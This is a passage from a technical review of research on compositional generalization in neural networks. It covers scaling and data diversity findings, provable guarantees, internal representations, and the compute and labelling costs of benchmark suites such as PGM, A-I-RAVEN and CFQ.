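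*Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* reports that small training sets led to poor results on new combinations even when they included every instruction at least once. Covering more pairs of instructions improved results beyond the effect of having more training data. When demonstrations were scarce, a small, well-chosen set of combinations worked better than a few demonstrations of every combination.

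### Scale and diversity

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, reached a more optimistic result with plain feedforward networks. Each task in their main experiment is a small network made by summing at most K of M available weight matrices. The trained network receives an input and a description of the combination, and has to reproduce the small network's output. More training combinations and larger networks both improved results on held-out combinations. The number of training combinations needed grew more slowly than the total number of possible combinations.

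With M at 16 and K at 3, the networks explained 95–100% of the variation in the correct outputs for held-out combinations, whether the description was a list of numbers, a sentence or a set of examples.

Redhardt and colleagues also prove that a feedforward network can approximate all these tasks with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to M, even though the number of combinations grows exponentially with K. The theorem assumes that the weight matrices and inputs are bounded and that the combination weights sum to at most 1. It shows that a compact general solution exists, but not that gradient descent will find it.

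The training data must also include every matrix, and no group of matrices may occur only with one another. If a group is isolated, several rules fit the training data exactly but disagree about combinations that mix matrices from inside and outside the group. Accuracy also fell when some matrices were merely rare, but not when a few were especially common.

A larger network may not help if the training data lacks variety. Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues tested networks with 1, 5 and 25 million weights in two of the COGITAO settings that withhold sequences of grid transformations. With the training set kept at 100,000 examples, the larger networks did not noticeably improve on the smaller ones. COGITAO also differs from Redhardt and colleagues' task in a way that could matter, because their matrices add together, whereas COGITAO applies its transformations one after another and their order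 changes the result.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, tested the effects of the amount of data and its variety separately. They trained networks to recognise two properties of an image, such as colour and shape. When each property had three values and each value appeared in only one combination, accuracy on new combinations stayed 60–80 percentage points below accuracy on familiar ones, even with four times as many images. Adding combinations helped much more. When training included at least three-quarters of them, accuracy on the rest exceeded 90% on most datasets. These scores are somewhat inflated because Uselis and colleagues used the test set to choose the best version of each network.

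As variety increased, the networks' internal representations became more additive, with the vector for a red square close to a vector for "red" plus a vector for "square". Uselis and colleagues prove that if the vectors add exactly and are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough for a simple classifier to get all the others right. The reason is much the same as in the 2×2 table, where three cells determine the fourth. Such vectors are hard to obtain, however, and emerged in these networks only after much more varied training.

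#### What a guarantee requires

Ahuja and Mansouri (2024), in *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization*, prove that certain simple transformers, recurrent networks and other sequence models must succeed on new combinations and on longer sequences. The exact conditions vary with the design, but they are roughly as follows:

- A network of the same kind could produce exactly the right answers.
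- The network has limited capacity. For example, it adds up features of the inputs and passes the sum through one simple, reversible layer.
- Training covers the full range of each input, or of each pair of inputs for transformers, though not every combination in a sequence.
- There is unlimited training data, and training reaches the lowest possible error.

The proof compares the trained network with the one that generates the right answers. If their outputs agree throughout the training region, they must also change by the same amount when any one input changes slightly. The networks' internal features are then the same apart from a linear transformation, so their outputs also agree on new combinations and longer sequences.

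The guarantee does not hold for networks of unlimited capacity. Such a network could be correct everywhere in the training region and off by a constant everywhere else. Its training error would be zero, so the training data would not rule it out. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) interprets these conditions in terms of a more general requirement that the network's structure match the task's and that its internal representations be unambiguous and no more complex than necessary.

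Ahuja and Mansouri's guarantee has to hold for every network that fits the training data, while an experiment only tests the networks that gradient descent finds. The guarantee therefore does not necessarily conflict with Redhardt and colleagues' finding that larger networks do better. Large networks may do well because training tends to produce simple solutions, and a general rule is simpler than a list of exceptions. Nobody has yet proved when this tendency is strong enough for a network to learn the general rule.

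### Which benchmark results the theory explains

Conjunction-wise additivity fits the results on PGM, where networks combine familiar triples much better than they handle a new one. A network can score a candidate answer by adding a value for each familiar triple that the candidate satisfies, but training provides no value for a held-out triple. This is only an analogy, because the theorem assumes that the attributes are already known, while a PGM network starts from pixels.

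The memorisation leak resembles what happened in COGITAO, where networks learned some pairs of transformations as single operations. The leak may also help explain why Attribute Invariant Networks succeed, since having separate layers for each attribute may make them less likely to store pairs. The harm from rare parts matches the networks' difficulty in SCAN with "jump", which appeared in only one training command. Incomplete coverage explains part of He and colleagues' reinforcement-learning results, because training on single steps leaves out the transitions between them.

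Other results remain unexplained. Training with rule labels greatly improved accuracy on PGM's held-out attribute pairs without any additional puzzles. A theory based only on which combinations occur in training can't explain this, and neither can one that keeps the network's features fixed. The theories also explain little about why some networks' scores on held-out combinations vary so much between seeds. Outsiders also can't check the coverage conditions for a pretrained model whose training data are private.

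### Right answers and internal structure

Vegner and colleagues distinguish behavioural systematicity (giving the right answers to new combinations) from representational systematicity (building internal states from reusable parts). A network can have the first without the second. For example, the transformers trained only on final answers relied on equivalent sequences of functions from training. Similarly, a kernel model that solves the context task has no general rule for choosing the relevant feature. It stores a value for each pairing of a context with a feature, and the sums of these values happen to give the same answers as such a rule would.

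Models can also fail on new combinations even when information about the individual parts is available. Lippl and Stachenfeld's kernel models started from separated attributes and still failed because of leaks and shortcuts. Some of Redhardt and colleagues' networks received the parts of each task as a plain list, but a simple linear method could no longer recover this information from the deeper layers, and these networks generalised poorly. In Uselis and colleagues' networks, a linear classifier trained on every combination could read both properties almost perfectly at moderate levels of variety, but the networks themselves got only 60–80% of new combinations right because their output layers could not use this information reliably. Vegner and colleagues compare such cases to a young child who knows that a hidden toy still exists but is too distracted to look for it.

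Measurements of a network's internal activity are therefore useful only if they concern the right property. Redhardt and colleagues found that the more accurately a linear method could recover a task's parts from this activity, the better the network did on new combinations. They found the same correlation in four image generators that had to combine several concepts in one picture. They also proved that if a model is right on nearly all combinations, and different combinations usually give different outputs, someone could work out which combination the model received. This guarantee is weak, because comparing the model's answers with those for every possible combination may be enough to work that out, and the comparison would not show how the model stores the parts. A stronger test would change the internal state for one part, such as replacing "red" with "blue", and check whether the answer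 changes to match in combinations the network has never seen.

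## What large suites cost to build and run

With an ordinary benchmark, researchers train a network once and score it once. With a suite of regimes, they have to train it again for each regime, because the combinations that one regime withholds appear in the training data of another. The number of runs is therefore

`training runs = networks × regimes × seeds`

Training ten networks on eight regimes, with three seeds for each pairing, would take 240 runs. The compute needed for each run depends on the network, the size of the training set and the number of passes over it.

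### Counting examples

The three visual suites with rule-based regimes differ greatly in size:

| Suite | Regimes | Training puzzles per regime | All puzzles per regime | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGM | 8 | 1,200,000 | 1,420,000 | 11,360,000 |
| Visual Analogy Problems | 5 | 600,000 | 710,000 | 3,550,000 |
| A-I-RAVEN | 10 | 42,000 | 70,000 | 700,000 |

A PGM training set has about 29 times as many puzzles as an A-I-RAVEN training set. Each PGM puzzle has 16 images of 80 by 80 pixels, or 102,400 pixels. At one byte per pixel, a PGM regime takes up 145 gigabytes and the whole PGM suite about 1.2 terabytes. A-I-RAVEN would need about 72 gigabytes at the same image size. Compressed files are smaller, but a network still has to process every pixel.

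Once the generating program exists, adding examples takes hardly any extra human work, but adding variety still takes work. Keysers and colleagues note that they could have enlarged CFQ almost without limit by putting new names into the same questions, but they chose to use each question pattern only once. Their comparison of datasets shows that a dataset can have many examples but little variety. WikiSQL, a set of questions about database tables, has 80,654 questions but only 488 query patterns. CFQ has three times as many questions and 34,921 patterns, which took 443 rules to produce.

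### Counting runs

The next table shows the number of runs behind three sets of published results. The last column gives the total number of training examples the runs would process if each made one pass through its training data.

| Suite | Calculation | Runs | Examples per pass (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGM, 2018 | 2 networks × 8 regimes, with and without rule labels, plus 4 networks on neutral | 36 | 43 |
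| A-I-RAVEN, 2024 | 13 networks × 12 datasets × 3 seeds | 468 | 20 |
| CFQ, 2019 | 3 networks × 8 divergence levels × 3 splits × 5 repeats | 360 | 35 |

The 12 datasets in the second row are the ten regimes plus I-RAVEN and I-RAVEN-Mesh. The CFQ figure is a minimum, and none of the counts include the extra runs researchers used to choose settings.

A-I-RAVEN's 468 runs together process fewer than half as many puzzles per pass through the training data as PGM's 36 runs. Testing the same 13 networks on PGM's eight regimes with three seeds would take 312 runs and 374 million puzzles per pass, about 19 times as many puzzles as the A-I-RAVEN evaluation. The ratio over full training is probably lower, because networks usually make more passes over a smaller training set.

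The published details are not enough to calculate computing hours, energy use or money spent. Barrett and colleagues report using four GPUs (the processors that do most of the computation in training) for each model, but not for how long. Małkiński and Mańdziuk name one A100 GPU in their description of the A-I-RAVEN experiments but also give no hours, and Keysers and colleagues give no computing time for CFQ in their main text. The largest study of image networks, *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, includes a conference checklist with a question about the computing used per run and in total. The answer refers to a section that names the hardware but gives no times.

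The number of runs is an imperfect measure of compute because some runs are far longer than others. That study trained more than 5,000 networks, including six for which the researchers raised the number of passes from 250 to 60,000 to check whether results on car images improved late in training. Those six runs, which covered three pairs of factors with two seeds each, needed as many passes as 1,440 ordinary ones.

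The number of weights can also be a poor guide to how much computation a network needs. Attribute Invariant Networks have few extra weights, but with six attributes their shared layers need about six times as much computation as the same layers in an ordinary network.

### The move from PGM to RAVEN

PGM appeared in 2018 and RAVEN, with 70,000 puzzles, in 2019. According to Małkiński and Mańdziuk, research then moved towards RAVEN and its corrected versions because they needed far less computing. The two researchers were proposing a small suite of their own, which gave them a reason to favour this explanation, and RAVEN had other attractions, such as more varied layouts. But a single PGM regime is 20 times the size of RAVEN, so the difference in computing was very likely a large part of the reason.

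The move also changed what researchers measured. RAVEN withholds no rules. Researchers usually tested generalisation on it by training a network on one layout, such as a single central shape, and testing it on another with the same rules and attributes. This mainly tests whether a network can handle a new arrangement of objects. A-I-RAVEN brought withheld rules to the smaller format only in 2024.

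### Testing on the neutral regime alone

Researchers who stay with PGM can save computing by running most networks on the neutral regime only. In the original study, Barrett and colleagues ran WReN and the network without the grid on all eight regimes, and the other four networks on neutral alone. Running those four on the other seven regimes would have taken 28 more runs.

This saving assumes that the network that scores best in-distribution also scores best on withheld combinations. Results on A-I-RAVEN show that this assumption can be badly wrong. MRNet scored 86.7% on I-RAVEN and SCL scored 83.4%, so a researcher with money for only one of them would have picked MRNet. On A/Size, where the training data never varies size along a row, MRNet scored 20.6% and SCL scored 65.6%.

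Using a small network can be a better way to save compute. SCL has 0.6 million weights and DRNet has 24.7 million, yet SCL averaged higher over the ten regimes (56.3% against 54.8%).

### Seeds or puzzles?

Researchers also often save compute by training with fewer random seeds. In their 2025 paper on PoNG, Małkiński and Mańdziuk report the mean and spread across three seeds for A-I-RAVEN and the Visual Analogy Problems, but only a single figure without a spread for each PGM regime. The amount of training required could explain the difference. One pass with three seeds on all five analogy regimes covers 9 million puzzles, while one pass with a single seed on PGM's eight regimes covers 9.6 million. They also doubled the number of puzzles per weight update on the large datasets to shorten training.

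Training stopped after ten consecutive passes over the training set without improvement on the validation set. On PGM, those ten passes alone cover 12 million puzzles, the same number as 286 passes over an A-I-RAVEN training set.

Reporting the spread matters because results can vary widely between seeds. On A/Position, the network STSN averaged 36.1% with a standard deviation of 19.9 points. PrAE's standard deviation on A/Color-Arithmetic was 26.5 points. Most networks had standard deviations of 1 to 5 points, which is still enough to reverse many of the rankings in a typical results table.

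PGM's 200,000 test puzzles per regime don't reduce the variation between seeds. For a network that gets half of them right, the standard error from the choice of test puzzles is 0.1 points. With A-I-RAVEN's 14,000 it is 0.4 points, still negligible compared with the differences between seeds. If a research group has to choose, a second and third seed reduce the uncertainty much more than a larger test set. Even three seeds leave a lot of uncertainty. PoNG's standard deviation of 6.9 points on A/Type gives a standard error of 4 points on its average.

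### What smaller training sets give up

Shrinking the training set saves the most computing, because a network processes it many times. But the network may then fail because it was trained on too few examples, and in the results this looks the same as a failure to combine known rules in new ways.

A small suite may need rule labels just to get networks to learn the task, even with nothing withheld. When Małkiński and Mańdziuk trained PoNG on I-RAVEN-Mesh, its accuracy was 89.3% with rule labels and 32.7% without them. DIO learned PGM's neutral regime almost perfectly without labels, from 1.2 million training puzzles. The comparison is only suggestive, because the networks and puzzles differ. If a small suite does need labels, researchers can't easily use it to find out what networks learn from answers alone.

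A good validation score doesn't show that a training set is large enough. Keysers and colleagues cut CFQ's training data to a tenth, and all three networks still got more than 95% right on a random split. But in the later experiments with up to 900,000 questions, errors on withheld combinations were still falling at the largest sizes. A designer who cuts the data until the validation score starts to drop could therefore leave far too little for the held-out test.

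Strict splits also leave data unused. Each CFQ split uses 40% of the questions for training and 10% for validation and testing, and leaves out the other half. Keysers and colleagues found in informal trials that these proportions gave a good balance between a large training set and high compound divergence.

OMEGA, a mathematics benchmark, needs only about 1,000 training problems per split because it starts from a pretrained model. The model's developer has already paid for most of the training, but the benchmark's designers cannot control which combinations the model saw during pretraining.

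### Code in place of files

Małkiński and Mańdziuk publish code that generates all their datasets, so nobody has to host or download them. This saves storage and protects the suite against dead links. The code is also easy to modify, for example to withhold another attribute.

Code that generates puzzles can draw different pictures on different computers. PGM's shape sizes, for instance, are numbers specific to Matplotlib, the library that draws the puzzles, so a change in the library could alter the images. Małkiński and Mańdziuk reduce this risk by packaging the training software with fixed versions of everything it depends on, fixing the random seeds and, where possible, turning off hardware features that make results vary. A file of finished puzzles is larger, but groups that share it can be sure they used the same data.

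### One split for many factors

For images with labelled factors, the simplest strict method withholds one pair of factors at a time. Six factors make 15 pairs, so each network needs 15 runs per seed. Withholding three factors at a time would take 20. An orthotopic split, the method behind the compositional similarity index, covers all the pairs in one run. A separate run for each value of the index from 1 to 5 would take five runs.

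*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* used both methods, and more than 3,600 of its runs withheld a single pair. The five datasets in that part of the study had 27 pairs in total, so testing one network design with five seeds took 135 runs. Testing the same design and seeds on one orthotopic split per dataset would have taken 25.

The saving in runs costs training data. Suppose a quarter of each factor's values are reserved and no training image may contain two reserved values. With n factors that have equally common values, the share of images left for training is

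`0.75^n + n × 0.25 × 0.75^(n−1)`

The share of combinations left for training is 84% with three factors but 53% with six. Withholding a single pair would leave 94%. In the study, the orthotopic splits removed about 40% of the images and the single pairs about 10%. Test accuracy averaged 11.6 points lower with the orthotopic splits than with the single pairs. Some of this difference may come from the smaller and less varied training sets, and some from having to predict more factors at once.

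Factors with few values are a particular problem because withholding one of two values removes half the range, so the researchers left size out of the factors tested in the robot-arm photographs. Results for individual pairs also reveal problems that one overall score would have hidden, such as the widespread difficulty with shape and size. A group that cares about only a few pairs can withhold just those in a single split and keep more of its data.

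The researchers also tried a small-scale version of a safeguard that Csordás and colleagues recommend, a separate validation set of withheld combinations. They set aside one combination and used it to choose which stage of training to keep. On average, the chosen networks' test accuracy was 10.0 points below the best they had reached at any stage. Choosing by ordinary validation items left a gap of 9.3 points. One combination is evidently too few to be a reliable guide, and setting aside more would leave less data for training.

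### Labels for natural data

All these savings depend on knowing the factors in advance. The program supplies them for generated data. The robot-arm photographs are real, but the people who set up the scenes chose the object, its colour and its position, so they already had the labels.

People have to label ordinary photographs by hand. Barrett and colleagues suggest crowdsourcing the labels, for example to train a network on black horses and test it on white ones, but they give no price. The robot-arm dataset has 1,036,800 images, one for every combination of the values of its seven factors. Labelling seven factors in as many ordinary photographs would take about 7.3 million judgements, or 22 million if three people labelled each photograph.

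Withholding a single combination takes much less work than withholding many. To keep white horses out of training, someone only has to check each training image for a white horse. If a suite withholds many combinations, people have to label every factor in every image. A natural collection may also contain few or no examples of a rare combination, and researchers would have to find or make some before they could test it.

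Language is even harder to label by rule, as Keysers and colleagues judged when they rejected a set of reworded questions. More money would buy more labels, but labellers would still need an agreed list of rules to apply.
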